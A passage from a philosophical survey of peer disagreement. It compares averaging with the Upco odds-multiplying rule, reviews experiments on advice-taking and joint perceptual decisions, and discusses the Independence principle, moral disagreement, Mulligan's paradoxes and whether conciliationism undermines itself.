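| No drug, does not recover | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

The first doctor's credence that the patient will recover is 0.4, but it would fall to 0.33 if she learned that he had taken the drug. The second doctor's is 0.7, and it would fall to 0.69. Both therefore regard news of the drug as slightly bad. After they average, their shared credence in recovery is 0.55, and it would rise to 0.59 if they learned that he had taken the drug. They now both regard the news as good, although neither has learned anything about the drug. As in the fingerprint case, the order also matters, because they would end at 0.51 instead of 0.59 if they learned this before averaging.

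Jehle and Fitelson conclude that nobody can always average exactly and also follow conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. Under that rule, when you learn that the patient took the drug, your new credence in recovery should equal your earlier credence in recovery on the supposition that the patient took it. But Christensen asked peers only to "come close" to splitting the difference, so Jehle and Fitelson looked for rules that end near the midpoint and still meet the Bayesian requirements. Such rules exist, but their results are not always very close to the midpoint. In the drug example, at least one credence must miss it by more than a sixteenth, and in other examples the gap must exceed 0.1.

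Peers who always move by the same amount will sometimes end with slightly different credences, so a defender of approximate averaging also has to give up either equal movement or exact agreement, both of which people tend to associate with equal weight. Jehle and Fitelson leave the choice to the view's supporters. McCutcheon (2019), in *What the "Equal Weight View" is*, criticises their case against splitting the difference and points to special situations in which Bayesian updating comes close to doing so. But he also reports an older result by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera that a person who always splits the difference with a peer is liable to have credences that do not fit together over time.

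None of this refutes Elga's version of the equal-weight view, which requires neither of the options Jehle and Fitelson give its defenders and does not always lead to the midpoint. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that equal weight is a kind of symmetry. If your credence is 0.3 and your peer's is 0.8, you should end up with the same credence as if yours had been 0.8 and hers 0.3. Averaging has this symmetry, but so do many other rules.

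### Multiplying the odds

The rule that Easwaran and colleagues prefer is one of these. If your credence is *p* and your peer's is *q*, you should both move to

*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

They call the rule Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", and trace the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole. In terms of odds, the rule is simple multiplication. A credence of 0.96 corresponds to odds of 24 to 1, because 0.96 is 24 times 0.04, and a credence of 0.97 corresponds to about 32 to 1. Multiplying the two gives the doctors odds of nearly 800 to 1 that the dosage is correct, or a credence of about 0.999.

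By Bayes' theorem, when you learn your peer's credence *q*, you should multiply your odds by how likely she was to report that figure if the claim is true, divided by how likely she was to report it if the claim is false. Under Upco, this ratio is *q*/(1 − *q*). That is right if she started from even odds and her confidence matches her accuracy, since among the claims to which she gives 0.96, 24 will be true for each one that is false. The rule also assumes that, given whether the claim is true, her report does not depend on yours.

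Easwaran and colleagues present Upco as a shortcut. They think you should ideally work out the ratio from everything you know about the other person, but few people could do this for a professor they have just met. The table compares Upco with averaging.

| Your credence | Your peer's credence | Average | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.965 | about 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
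| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The two rules agree when the credences are equally far from a half in opposite directions, as 0.9 and 0.1 are. Philosophers' examples often have this form, and Easwaran and colleagues suspect that this is why so many people took equal weight to mean averaging. Under Upco, a peer whose credence is 0.5 doesn't change yours, because she has found nothing that favours either side. Upco also gives the same result whatever order you meet your peers in. In the fingerprint case, it gives 0.5 whether Anna and Ben combine their credences before or after they learn about the prints, as long as they apply it to the full list of possibilities.

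Geometric pooling, Pettigrew's main alternative to linear pooling, also multiplies credences but then takes a root, which keeps the result within the range of the original figures. It gives 0.5 in the fingerprint case too. But it would leave the doctors at about 0.965, so their agreement still could not raise their confidence above the highest original figure.

With many people, Upco depends on the number of votes separating the two sides. If each juror is 80 per cent reliable, a unanimous vote of ten should make you exactly as confident as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Easwaran and colleagues accept this, given that the jurors judge independently. In practice, you should react to the two votes differently. You would expect about 1,600 of 2,010 such independent jurors to vote for the truth, so a nearly even split would be overwhelming evidence that you were wrong about their reliability or independence.

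### When two people share their evidence

Peers in the philosophical sense usually have the same evidence, so multiplying their odds can count that evidence more than once. Suppose three friends in Southern California are wondering whether Saturday will be sunny. They know only that four days in five are sunny, so each has a credence of 0.8. Upco would raise this to 0.98, although none of them has learned anything new from the others. Easwaran and colleagues correct this by dividing out the shared evidence. With two people, you multiply your odds by your friend's and divide by the odds that your common evidence supports. If each of you has separately seen a forecast and moved to 0.9, your odds are 9 to 1 each and the shared odds are 4 to 1. The result is 81/4 to 1, a credence of about 0.95.

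This correction requires a figure for what the shared evidence supports, and peers often disagree about that figure. Easwaran and colleagues therefore apply Upco to how strongly the evidence supports the claim, rather than to the claim itself. They adapt Christensen's example of two meteorologists who study the same data. Suppose each is sure that the data support rain to degree 0.6 or 0.4, and is 75 per cent confident that it is 0.6. Each therefore has a credence of 0.55 in rain. When they discover that they agree, each becomes 90 per cent confident that the data support 0.6, and their credence in rain rises to 0.58. If they applied Upco directly to rain, two of them would reach about 0.6 and ten would reach 0.88. When they apply it to what the data support, their credence in rain never rises above 0.6, however many colleagues agree, because they are all reading the same data.

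The restaurant bill is different, even though everyone at the table sees the same total. The evidence settles the answer, so your only doubt is whether you did the sum correctly. Your friend can make an error whether or not you do, so her answer is a separate check on yours. Upco is therefore safe to use here, but it would not be if you had both misread a smudged 3 as an 8, because comparing your answers would not reveal the shared mistake.

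When two people have separate evidence, the result also depends on what you apply Upco to. Suppose you toss a coin of unknown bias ten times and see eight heads, and your friend gets the same result with the same coin on another day. If you both began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, you each now have a credence of 0.75 that the next toss will be heads. Applying Upco to those credences gives 0.9, which is far too high for a coin that has landed heads 16 times in 20. Applying it to your credences about the coin's bias gives 0.77, the same figure as if you had seen all 20 tosses yourself. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) generalises this to opinions about objective chances, where Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, even if she never tells you what it was.

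Upco goes wrong if your peers have already consulted each other, in much the same way as the modest people guessing sweets in a jar. Suppose your credence is 0.8 and two peers are each at 0.6. Combining their separate opinions with yours should take you to 0.9. But if the two have already compared notes and moved to 0.69, combining your credence with both of theirs takes you to 0.95, because you count each peer's original opinion twice. Easwaran and colleagues correct this by giving each peer half the usual weight, which in a multiplicative rule means taking the square root of the peer's odds. They know of no simple formula for the common case in which people's opinions overlap only partly.

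Upco also gives more influence to whoever is more confident. If you are at 0.4 and your peer is at 0.9, you move nearly all the way to her view and she hardly moves. This is reasonable if people are confident when they have good grounds to be. If she says 0.9 about everything, Upco gives her too much influence when she lacks such grounds. Averaging limits the damage, since she can pull you at most halfway. Which rule would do better in practice therefore depends partly on how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

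### Taking advice

In most experiments on advice, people estimate a quantity rather than report credences, and averaging makes better sense for estimates. If the truth is 1900 and two people guess 1880 and 1910, their average of 1895 is closer than either guess. If they guess 1910 and 1930, the average is 20 years out, which is worse than the better guess but equal to the average error from picking one of the two at random. Compared with picking at random, averaging therefore reduces the expected error when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth and leaves it unchanged when they don't.

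In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate quantities such as the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. People gave the advice less weight than their own first answers. They also quickly formed opinions of advisers, who could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. In experiments of this kind, people typically move about 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, whereas under the equal-weight view they should move 50 per cent.

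That average combines two habits. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009), found that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them, and that they favour choosing. Most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had averaged every time. Soll and Larrick also analysed when each strategy works better, and found that averaging is more accurate across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

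A simple calculation shows why. Suppose your typical error is 1, your errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither of you tends to guess too high or too low. The table gives the typical error of the combined estimate.

| Adviser's typical error | Equal weights | 70 per cent on your own estimate | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
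| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 0.95 |

Giving an adviser's estimate the same weight as your own improves on your estimate alone as long as the adviser's typical error is less than about 1.7 times yours and your errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3 times. Always giving your own estimate 70 per cent of the weight loses little accuracy when the two of you are equally good, and is close to ideal when you are somewhat better. It loses much more when the adviser is the better judge, which is the case for one person in any unequal pair.

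People can see their own reasons but usually see only the adviser's number, so they naturally find their own estimate better supported. In the experiments, people who trust this feeling tend to lose accuracy, and to that extent the results support Christensen's view that it should carry no weight. But the experiments can't show that the feeling is always misleading, because the average result would be the same if a minority had good grounds for keeping their own estimates.

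Part of the benefit of advice might come from thinking again. *Perceptual judgments made better by indirect interactions* describes an experiment that controlled for this. People judged the location of an object, saw another person's judgement and took turns revising. Pairs who looked from the same viewpoint were more accurate than individuals who had similar chances to revise but saw nobody else's answer.

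### Pairs who share their confidence

Two people who exchange only yes-or-no answers cannot gain from equal weighting in this way. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, they will be right as often as the average of the two. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time and someone who is right 70 per cent of the time will together be right 80 per cent of the time, as will two people who are each right 80 per cent of the time. They will know from their disagreements which answers to doubt, but to get more answers right, they need to know who is more likely to be correct on each occasion.

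*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments from 2010 in which Bahador Bahrami and colleagues tested whether people can work out by talking how much weight to give each other's judgement. Two people each saw a pair of brief displays and privately judged which contained the patch with the higher contrast. When their answers differed, they discussed them and made a joint decision. These joint decisions were more accurate than those of the better member alone when the two were about equally sensitive to contrast, but no better when one was much less sensitive.

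Bahrami's explanation is that people share how confident they feel and follow the stronger feeling. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives the formula. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how finely each person can distinguish contrasts, the pair's sensitivity is

(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

Each person's confidence reflects how strong the difference looks compared with the noise in her own vision. Adding two such reports adds the sensitivities but also combines the noise, so the formula divides the summed sensitivities by √2. Two equally sensitive partners are therefore about 41 per cent more sensitive together than either is alone. The benefit shrinks as the gap in sensitivity widens, and it disappears when the weaker partner is about 41 per cent as sensitive as the stronger. If she is only 20 per cent as sensitive, the pair will be about 15 per cent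 less sensitive than the stronger partner alone.

*Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* offers a rough check on the formula with different people. The study measured 18 pairs of younger adolescents and 16 pairs of older ones. On average, the weaker member was 70 per cent as sensitive as the stronger in the younger pairs and 76 per cent in the older, so the formula predicts pairs 1.20 and 1.24 times as sensitive as their stronger members. The actual figures were 1.13 and 1.25, though the difference between the age groups could easily be due to chance.

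The weakness of sharing confidence is that the same feeling can mean different things. A short-sighted person who says she is "fairly sure" may be comparing this display with her other attempts, most of which were a blur. Her partner takes the phrase to mean what he would mean by it. If both gave credences that matched their accuracy, she would seldom go far above 0.5, and Upco would automatically give her little influence.

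Some evidence suggests that changing how partners report confidence can help when one is less accurate than the other. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reviews experiments in which researchers made one partner less accurate by adding visual noise to that person's display. Pairs who talked freely lost the benefit of working together, even when the same partner had the noisy display every time. Pairs who reported their confidence on a non-verbal scale supplied by the experimenters kept that benefit. But when the partners were about equally good, the scale helped them less than free conversation did.

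Conversation also contributes something beyond stated confidence. *Does interaction matter?* compared discussion between partners with a rule of always following the more confident one. The rule was as accurate as discussion when partners were nearly equally reliable, but less accurate when they weren't. People apparently learn something about how far to trust each other's confidence, even if they don't use what they learn as fully as they could.

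### Equal weight between unequal partners

Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, measured how much weight partners in a joint perceptual task gave to each other's opinions, and compared it with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate. In Denmark, Iran and China, people gave their partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, however much the two differed in skill. They did so even when the experimenters told them how large the difference was, and even when they could earn money by making the pair more accurate. Mahmoodi and colleagues call this the equality bias. It reduces a pair's accuracy most when the gap in skill is large.

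Different tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that people give advice too little weight. Someone revising her own guess about a date can ignore a stranger's number without offending anyone, but when partners who disagree must settle on one answer, one has to overrule the other face to face. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may treat partners as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for difficult decisions. In both kinds of experiment, though, the less accurate person keeps more influence over the answer than her record justifies.

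Partners can also lose the signals that would show them which of them is better. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that partners' confidence ratings tend to grow more similar over repeated trials. Once both routinely say they are 70 per cent sure, they can't use their ratings to decide whom to follow. Speed can mislead them too. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* reports an experiment in which the partner who needed less evidence before deciding tended to answer first, which limited the pair's accuracy.

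Telling people to trust themselves more would not solve the problem. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes earlier work in which testosterone made people give more weight to their own opinions. The better partners deferred less, which should have helped, but the worse partners also became more stubborn, and the pairs gained even less from working together. The better partner has to become firmer while the worse one gives way, so they need to agree on which of them is better.

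The equality bias is not an objection to the equal-weight view, because these partners were not peers. Under Elga's rule, the better judge in an unequal pair should count for more. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) reports the same point from Bahrami, who thinks a household choosing a gas or electricity supplier may do best to give more weight to the member who is much better with money.

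But abandoning equal weights helps only if you have good evidence that one person is better. Suppose one of two judges has twice the typical error of the other, and their errors are independent. Following the better judge is then more accurate than averaging their estimates, as the table of errors shows. But if you have to guess which judge is better, picking one gives a smaller average squared error than averaging only if you guess right more than 11 times in 12. If the worse judge's typical error is three times as large, you need to guess right more than 13 times in 16. If it is less than about 1.7 times as large, averaging is more accurate even if you always know which judge is better.

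Equal weighting therefore works well between people of similar skill who make different mistakes, and between people whose relative skill nobody has measured. When a record shows that one person is much better, giving that person's judgement more weight works better. Experimenters can provide such a record in the laboratory, because each display has a correct answer and a pair can judge hundreds of displays. Two economists who disagree about a minimum wage may have no settled questions on which to compare their records, and each may think the other got most earlier questions wrong.

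## When a party's competence, or the rule itself, is in dispute

Conciliationists say that two economists who disagree should not judge each other's competence by their answers to the disputed question, even if they have no settled questions on which to compare their records. Their principle, called Independence, requires each to assess the other's credentials "in a way that is independent of the reasoning behind one's own initial belief" (Christensen, quoted in Mulligan, *Disagreement, Peerhood, and Three Paradoxes of Conciliationism*).

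In the restaurant case, Independence forbids you to argue that the share is $43, so your friend, though as good at sums as you are, must have made a mistake this time. That argument uses the disputed answer to discredit the person who disputes it. Christensen forbids this because the same argument works against anybody. An amateur could use it to dismiss a whole profession, concluding that every expert who contradicted him had made a mistake. You may still use anything you know that doesn't depend on your reasoning about the share, such as how much wine your friend has drunk or how often she has been wrong before.

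Even some conciliationists find the Independence principle too strong. Mulligan, who favours conciliation, accepts only a weaker form of the principle and lists Kelly, Lackey and Ernest Sosa among its critics. Errol Lord's 2014 "obituary" for the conciliatory view was an attack on Independence.

### How much reasoning to set aside

Independence is easy to apply to a sum because the reasoning behind your answer has only a few steps. In other disputes, it is hard to say where that reasoning ends. If you set aside your belief that the death penalty is wrong but keep your belief that the state may never kill, you will conclude that anyone who defends executions is a poor judge of them, and you will learn nothing from the disagreement. But if you set aside everything connected with the question, you may have no basis left for judging anyone.

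Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, imagines someone who believes the world will end tomorrow because a clairvoyant saw it in his tea leaves. You can't dismiss him by saying that the world will still be here or that tea leaves are no evidence, since he disputes both. You may have to set aside your whole scientific picture of the world. If he also rejects induction, and so doesn't expect the future to resemble the past, you can't point to the failure of earlier prophecies. You are then like an outsider who knows only that two people have very different views of the world and has no idea which of them is more likely to be right.

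Elga gives a more realistic example, in which Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about related questions such as souls and rights. If Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she can still count Beth's other answers as mistakes, and she will expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth can do the same to Ann. If they have discussed ten related questions and agreed on two, each will think the other got only two right. These scores measure how often they agree, so they would be the same whichever of them was the better judge.

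If Ann instead sets aside all the allied questions, Elga thinks there may be no fact of the matter about how reliable she takes Beth to be. In a comparison Vavova quotes, he says you can work out what you would think of Jennifer Lopez apart from what the tabloids say, but not apart from the fact that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on it. Ann's opinion of Beth's moral judgement similarly depends on Ann's own answers to the allied questions. Either way, Ann has no grounds to count Beth as a peer, so the equal-weight view does not require her to move to the midpoint.

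This makes the view less demanding, but it also means that the more two political camps disagree, the less either has to learn from the other. Judging people by your own beliefs is sometimes harmless. If a stranger thinks Paris is in Spain, you can reasonably discount his opinion about the capital of Australia. But you could show him his mistake in an atlas, whereas Ann has no comparable evidence to show Beth.

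### Moral opponents as peers

Kieran Setiya argues that conciliationism leads to moral scepticism, because peers often disagree about ethics and would have to suspend judgement about most of it. Vavova answers him by extending Elga's reasoning. Suppose you think abortion is permissible and meet several people who think it is wrong. A friend who shares the rest of your moral views should worry you most, because you can judge her by those many shared views, and by them she seems reliable. An opponent at the other end of the political spectrum should worry you less. Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about every other moral question too, should not worry you at all, because you have no basis for trusting her moral judgement.

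You also have no independent reason to rate yourself above Clarisse, and Nathan King thinks this is enough to undermine your belief at least partly. On a strict version of Independence he would be right, because you would have to move towards an opponent unless you had independent reason to think yourself the better judge. On Vavova's version, you have to move only if you have good independent reason to think your opponent at least as likely as you to be right. Following Christensen, she rejects the strict version because of people like Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything, even the colour of snow. Zelda disputes anything you could appeal to against her, so you would have to give up nearly all your beliefs. This general scepticism has little to do with the evidence that disagreement provides.

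Setiya also objects that if there is no fact about how reliable you should take Zelda to be, then on Elga's rule there is no fact about what you should believe once she disagrees with you, which is no better than scepticism. Vavova replies that conciliationism covers only one kind of evidence. She compares it with David Lewis's principle that your credence should match the objective chance when you know it, so if you know that a coin is fair, your credence in heads should be a half. When you know nothing about the chances, the principle does not apply, and you have to go by whatever else you know. Vavova admits that carrying on as before whenever conciliationism does not apply "smacks of a kind of epistemic narcissism", but she thinks the only way to avoid this completely is to accept scepticism.

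Vavova also thinks that genuine moral disputes between peers are rarer than they look. People who disagree about the death penalty may really disagree about whether it deters murder, which is a factual question. Kant and Mill would both tell you not to kick puppies, though for different reasons. The number of peers on each side also matters. If 70 of your 100 peers agree with you and 30 do not, you should lose some confidence but need not suspend judgement. In the remaining cases, such as when two friends share an outlook but disagree about euthanasia, she accepts that both should suspend judgement. She doesn't find this absurd, because the evidence on hard moral questions is murky and people have strong personal reasons to misread it.

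Her defence depends on how much you and your opponent have in common. James Fritz argues in *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) that you usually have a great deal in common, and he gives conciliationists a dilemma about which questions count as part of a dispute. If only abortion counts as disputed between Ann and Beth, Ann can use her views about souls and rights to dismiss Beth's judgement, which Fritz thinks permits dogmatism. A great deal would also depend on a superficial question, such as whether the existence of souls belongs to the same subject as the morality of abortion. If the allied questions count as disputed too, Ann and Beth still share many ordinary moral beliefs, for example that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children. Fritz thinks this gives Ann good reason to trust Beth's moral judgement, so she has to move towards Beth's view.

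The same reasoning applies to convictions that many people would be appalled to give up. In *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, Fritz and McPherson use the example of the judgement that homosexuality is morally permissible, a contested view on which it seems natural to hold firm. Someone who rejects it may be intelligent and honest, and may agree with you about most other moral questions. If those shared beliefs make him a peer, you should lose much of your confidence when you learn that he disagrees.

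Shared beliefs may not be enough to make someone a peer in Elga's sense, which requires that the two people be equally likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose Ann and Beth agree on 90 moral questions out of a hundred and are right about all 90. Each is then at least 90 per cent reliable. But Ann might be right about all ten of the others, or Beth might be, and whether they are peers depends only on those ten. So Ann has reason to think Beth a good judge, but not yet to think her a peer. On Vavova's version of Independence, Ann may therefore keep her view. But it is hard to accept that she can disregard someone who is right nine times in ten as completely as she would disregard Clarisse.

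A conciliationist can more comfortably keep a secure conviction if she has independent evidence that her opponents are mistaken. Vavova quotes Russ Shafer-Landau's suggestion that failures of nerve, sympathy or imagination may explain many real moral disputes. If Ann has noticed that Beth rarely imagines herself in other people's positions, Ann has a reason to discount Beth's opinion, and that reason doesn't depend on the answer to the question they dispute. Ann should also ask whether Beth could find a similar failure in her.

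### When someone's competence is in doubt

You may also have reason to doubt your own competence, even if nobody disagrees with you. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, describes a man who does a calculation in a sealed chamber and then learns that the air is low in oxygen. People who are short of oxygen make many mistakes but feel clear-headed. If only one in six of them gets such calculations right, his credence in his answer should be about one sixth, however sure he feels. Independence applies here too, since redoing the sum in the same chamber can't show that he is an exception.

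There is evidence that people mark essays differently when the name at the top sounds female or Black. Christensen has never noticed this bias in his own marking, but he thinks he should be less confident in his marks if he does not grade anonymously. He makes a similar case about philosophers' opinions. David Bourget analysed a 2020 survey of philosophers and found that any two of them are likely to disagree on roughly half of its 100 questions. A philosopher who thinks he is right about nearly all the questions must therefore think he is either very lucky or far more talented than his colleagues.

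Other people can also tell you that you have misjudged your opponent. In the first of Mulligan's three paradoxes, you have lost confidence in a claim because Francis, whom you consider a peer, denies it. Richard, whose judgement of people you respect, then tells you that Francis is not your peer. This seems a reason to regain your confidence, but it also suggests that you are not a very good judge of people. If the disputed claim is that Vanessa will get an A in her philosophy exam, you need to judge people well to get it right. Mulligan thinks your confidence should then fall, although conciliationism seems to imply that it should rise.

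You can combine the two effects using the formula for yes-or-no questions. If you rated both yourself and Francis at 0.8, your credence fell to 0.5 when he disagreed. Suppose Richard persuades you that Francis is only 0.6 reliable. Your credence should rise to about 0.73. If you also lower your own reliability to 0.7, it should rise only to about 0.61, and if you put yourself below 0.6, it should fall below 0.5. It is not paradoxical that the result depends on how much you have learned about yourself and Francis. It is harder to know what to do if someone disputes Richard's judgement of people, another person disputes that critic's judgement, and so on. Mulligan thinks conciliationists need a method for this and do not have one.

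In the second paradox, your doubts about your judgement of people also affect your opinion of Richard. If you were wrong about Francis, you may be wrong about Richard too. You should then take Richard less seriously, and so think better of Francis again. Mulligan concludes that you have to be both less and more confident that Francis is your peer. But two opposite influences on a credence don't contradict each other, and together they can leave you a little less sure of both men.

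In the third paradox, a peer denies being one. Mulligan imagines that his friend Jimmy, whom he takes to be his equal, tells him, "I'm not your intellectual equal", and advises him to ignore Jimmy's opinions. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, adds figures and calls the listener Tom. Tom's credence that Jimmy is his peer is 0.9 and Jimmy's is 0.1, so Tom moves to 0.5. But he moved only because he trusted Jimmy's judgement, which he now has reason to doubt. Gausselin reports Aleks Knoks's reply that this can happen whenever people say something that implies they are unreliable. If a colleague says she is too tired to think straight, you have some reason to doubt everything she says, including that, but you would be foolish to ignore the warning.

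Gausselin thinks the problem becomes more serious if Tom and Jimmy also disagree about something else. In his example, they spend a summer studying internalism, a theory about what justifies beliefs. Tom concludes that it is false and Jimmy that it is true, so Tom suspends judgement. The next day Jimmy says that he is not Tom's equal. Tom has good evidence that Jimmy is a peer, so he should keep suspending judgement about internalism. But he should also give weight to Jimmy's claim, which means he should stop regarding Jimmy as a peer and go back to rejecting internalism. He can't do both. Gausselin borrows a comparison from Elga, in which nobody can follow all of a consumer magazine's advice because it recommends one toaster but also recommends following a rival magazine, which recommends a different toaster.

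Mulligan hopes that a better account of what a peer is would resolve such cases. Gausselin doubts it, because a friend you regard as a peer might argue that nobody can ever rationally identify a peer, and that argument would cause the same trouble whichever account you accept.

Tom may have a simpler way out. Jimmy's remark is itself evidence about whether Jimmy is a peer, so Tom's evidence has changed since the day before. Suppose Tom's credence that internalism is false would be 0.5 if he were sure Jimmy was his equal, and 0.9 if he were sure Jimmy's opinion was worthless. If he now thinks the two possibilities equally likely, his credence should be 0.7. Gausselin would object that Jimmy is a peer and that the remark is misleading. But on Elga's version of the equal-weight view, you should go by your own assessment of an adviser even when misleading evidence has made it wrong.

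### Applying the rule to itself

Philosophers also disagree about conciliationism. Kelly, Titelbaum and Wedgwood reject it, and Gausselin quotes Christensen's 2009 estimate that opinion was roughly evenly divided. If the critics are peers, conciliationism seems to require its supporters to give it up. Christensen's *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) illustrates the problem with Connie, who has a credence of 0.99 in conciliationism until she meets Steadman, an equally able philosopher who is just as confident of a steadfast view. She then moves to 0.5. This is awkward for conciliationism but doesn't refute it, because a view can be true even when the evidence points the other way, just as a defendant can be innocent when the evidence suggests that he is guilty.

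The problem gets worse if Connie's doubts about the rule affect how she applies it. At a credence of 0.5, she thinks it is as likely as not that she should have stayed at 0.99. If she averages what the two views recommend, she goes back up to about 0.75. That makes her more inclined to conciliate, so repeating the calculation takes her down to about 0.62, then up to 0.68, and so on. Brian Weatherson worried that someone in her position could never settle on a credence. Matt Weiner showed that she can, because the figures converge on about two thirds.

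Christensen finds the calculation suspicious. The more confident Connie is in either conciliationism or the steadfast view, the more the calculation lowers her confidence in that view. He concludes that her beliefs should not depend so simply on her opinions about rules.

Elga raised a more serious objection in 2010, which does not depend on averaging. Suppose the arguments alone would give you a credence of 0.9 in internalism, and other philosophers' dissent brings you down to 0.52. You then learn how many philosophers reject conciliationism and become unsure whether you should have moved so far. That doubt seems to be a reason to go back above 0.52. But conciliationism requires exactly 0.52, so following it has given you a reason to break it. You are in the same position as the reader of the toaster magazine. Elga concluded that conciliatory views "stand refuted".

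Christensen points out that the objection also relies on what philosophers call level-connection, the principle that your confidence in a claim should fit your opinion about how much confidence is rational. Without it, you could keep your credence of 0.52 in internalism while doubting the rule that led you there. But conciliationists can't easily give up level-connection. When your friend gets $45, you lose confidence in your answer of $43 because you suspect you reasoned badly, and without level-connection that suspicion might not matter.

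The objection also applies to rules that hardly anyone would want to abandon. In Christensen's example, you think about a claim for ten minutes and decide it is true, then learn that many people, most of them cleverer than you, have thought long and hard about it and have all independently decided it is false. Under a rule he calls Minimal Humility, you should become less confident. But such people could also reject Minimal Humility, and you would then have the same problem. It also arises for Kelly's total-evidence view and for the rule that you should doubt opinions you acquired through brainwashing. If the objection refutes all of these, it is more likely to be mistaken than they are.

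Bryan Frances suggests that you could follow a conciliatory rule while believing only that it is close to the truth. Christensen replies that able philosophers dispute this weaker claim too. Jonathan Matheson, whose reply Gausselin discusses, argues that advice about which rule to follow comes before any other advice, so if conciliationism leads you to adopt a different rule, you should then follow only that rule. This removes the conflict between instructions, but it also means that a conciliationist surrounded by enough steadfast philosophers should become steadfast.

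Elga's own reply is that you should conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement, where you should be certain that your rule is correct. He denies that this exception is arbitrary, because any basic rule for forming beliefs has to endorse itself to be consistent. The exception removes the contradiction, but many bad rules could also endorse themselves. Someone who followed the rule of believing the opposite of whatever experts think could be consistent, provided he was certain of that rule too. You would still need ordinary philosophical arguments to choose between self-endorsing rules.

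Christensen objects that those arguments are as fallible as any others in philosophy. Suppose you are unsure about internalism because able philosophers dispute it, but certain about how to respond to disagreement even though able philosophers dispute that too. You must then think you are unusually reliable on that one subject or were unusually lucky, and you have no independent reason to think either. Such an exception would not help Tom either. As Gausselin notes, whether someone is your peer is an ordinary factual question (your friend may be as good a judge as you when sober but not when drunk), and it would be absurd to be dogmatic about it.

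Christensen replied in 2013 that rationality includes several ideals, which sometimes conflict. One is to take evidence of your own mistakes seriously, and another is level-connection. You can usually satisfy both by conciliating, but if you get good evidence against conciliationism itself, you will fall short of one whatever you believe. He thinks both ideals can still be correct, just as two promises can both be binding even when you can't keep both.

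He argues that such conflicts arise even when nobody is applying a rule to itself. Suppose you correctly prove a theorem of logic and an expert logician then tells you your proof is faulty. You should become less confident, but the standard theory of credences requires complete confidence in every logical truth. So you can't fully respect both logic and the evidence that you made a mistake.

The main drawback of Christensen's reply is that it gives less guidance than Elga's. You cannot use it to work out whether to keep your credence of 0.52 in internalism or raise it. Christensen thinks the answer will vary from case to case and doubts that any tidy formula could supply it. He also accepts that the most rational credences will sometimes violate the laws of probability. Critics might worry that philosophers could then excuse any contradiction by appealing to conflicting ideals, but he answers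 that these conflicts arise only when people reflect critically on their own thinking. Elga's reply gives clearer instructions but requires a certainty that nobody is in a position to have, so Christensen's is more believable, even though it leaves Connie with a harder decision.

In *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, March 2026), Christensen argues that a modest person can doubt modesty, stay modest and be fully rational in doing so. In his example, a student named Modini is considering Newcomb's Problem. On the arguments alone, she would have a credence of 0.95 that one should take both boxes, but she lowers it to 0.75 after learning that just over 70 per cent of decision theorists agree and over 20 per cent would take one box. Some senior students then tell her that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence that they may be mistaken. Since they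 know more philosophy than she does, she modestly concludes that they are probably right. She now thinks her credence of 0.75 is irrational, but she keeps it.

Modini's case is one of epistemic akrasia, since she believes something in a way she considers irrational. Christensen and others had defended such beliefs on the ground that the person expects them to be more accurate than the beliefs she considers rational. The 2026 article argues that this defence is not always available. Suppose the senior students also persuade another student, Armod, that one should measure a credence's inaccuracy by its distance from the truth, not by the square of that distance. If his credence is 0.75, he expects it to be 0.375 from the truth on average, but he expects a credence of 0.95 to be only 0.275 away. So he has to expect the senior students' way of believing to be more accurate than his own.

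Christensen thinks Armod is still rational to stay at 0.75. If you know that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, your credence in heads should be 0.6, even though certainty in heads would have a smaller average absolute distance from the truth. Armod can respond sensibly to disagreement without a theory of accuracy, just as you can respond sensibly to the evidence about the coin without one.

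Christensen now argues that whether you should revise a belief you consider irrational depends on what you think makes it irrational. If the man in the chamber learns that his answer is irrational because he was short of oxygen, he also learns that it may well be wrong. Armod thinks his credence is irrational only because he listened to other people, which has no bearing on how many boxes to take, so he has no reason to change it. Christensen no longer thinks conciliationists have a problem to solve here.

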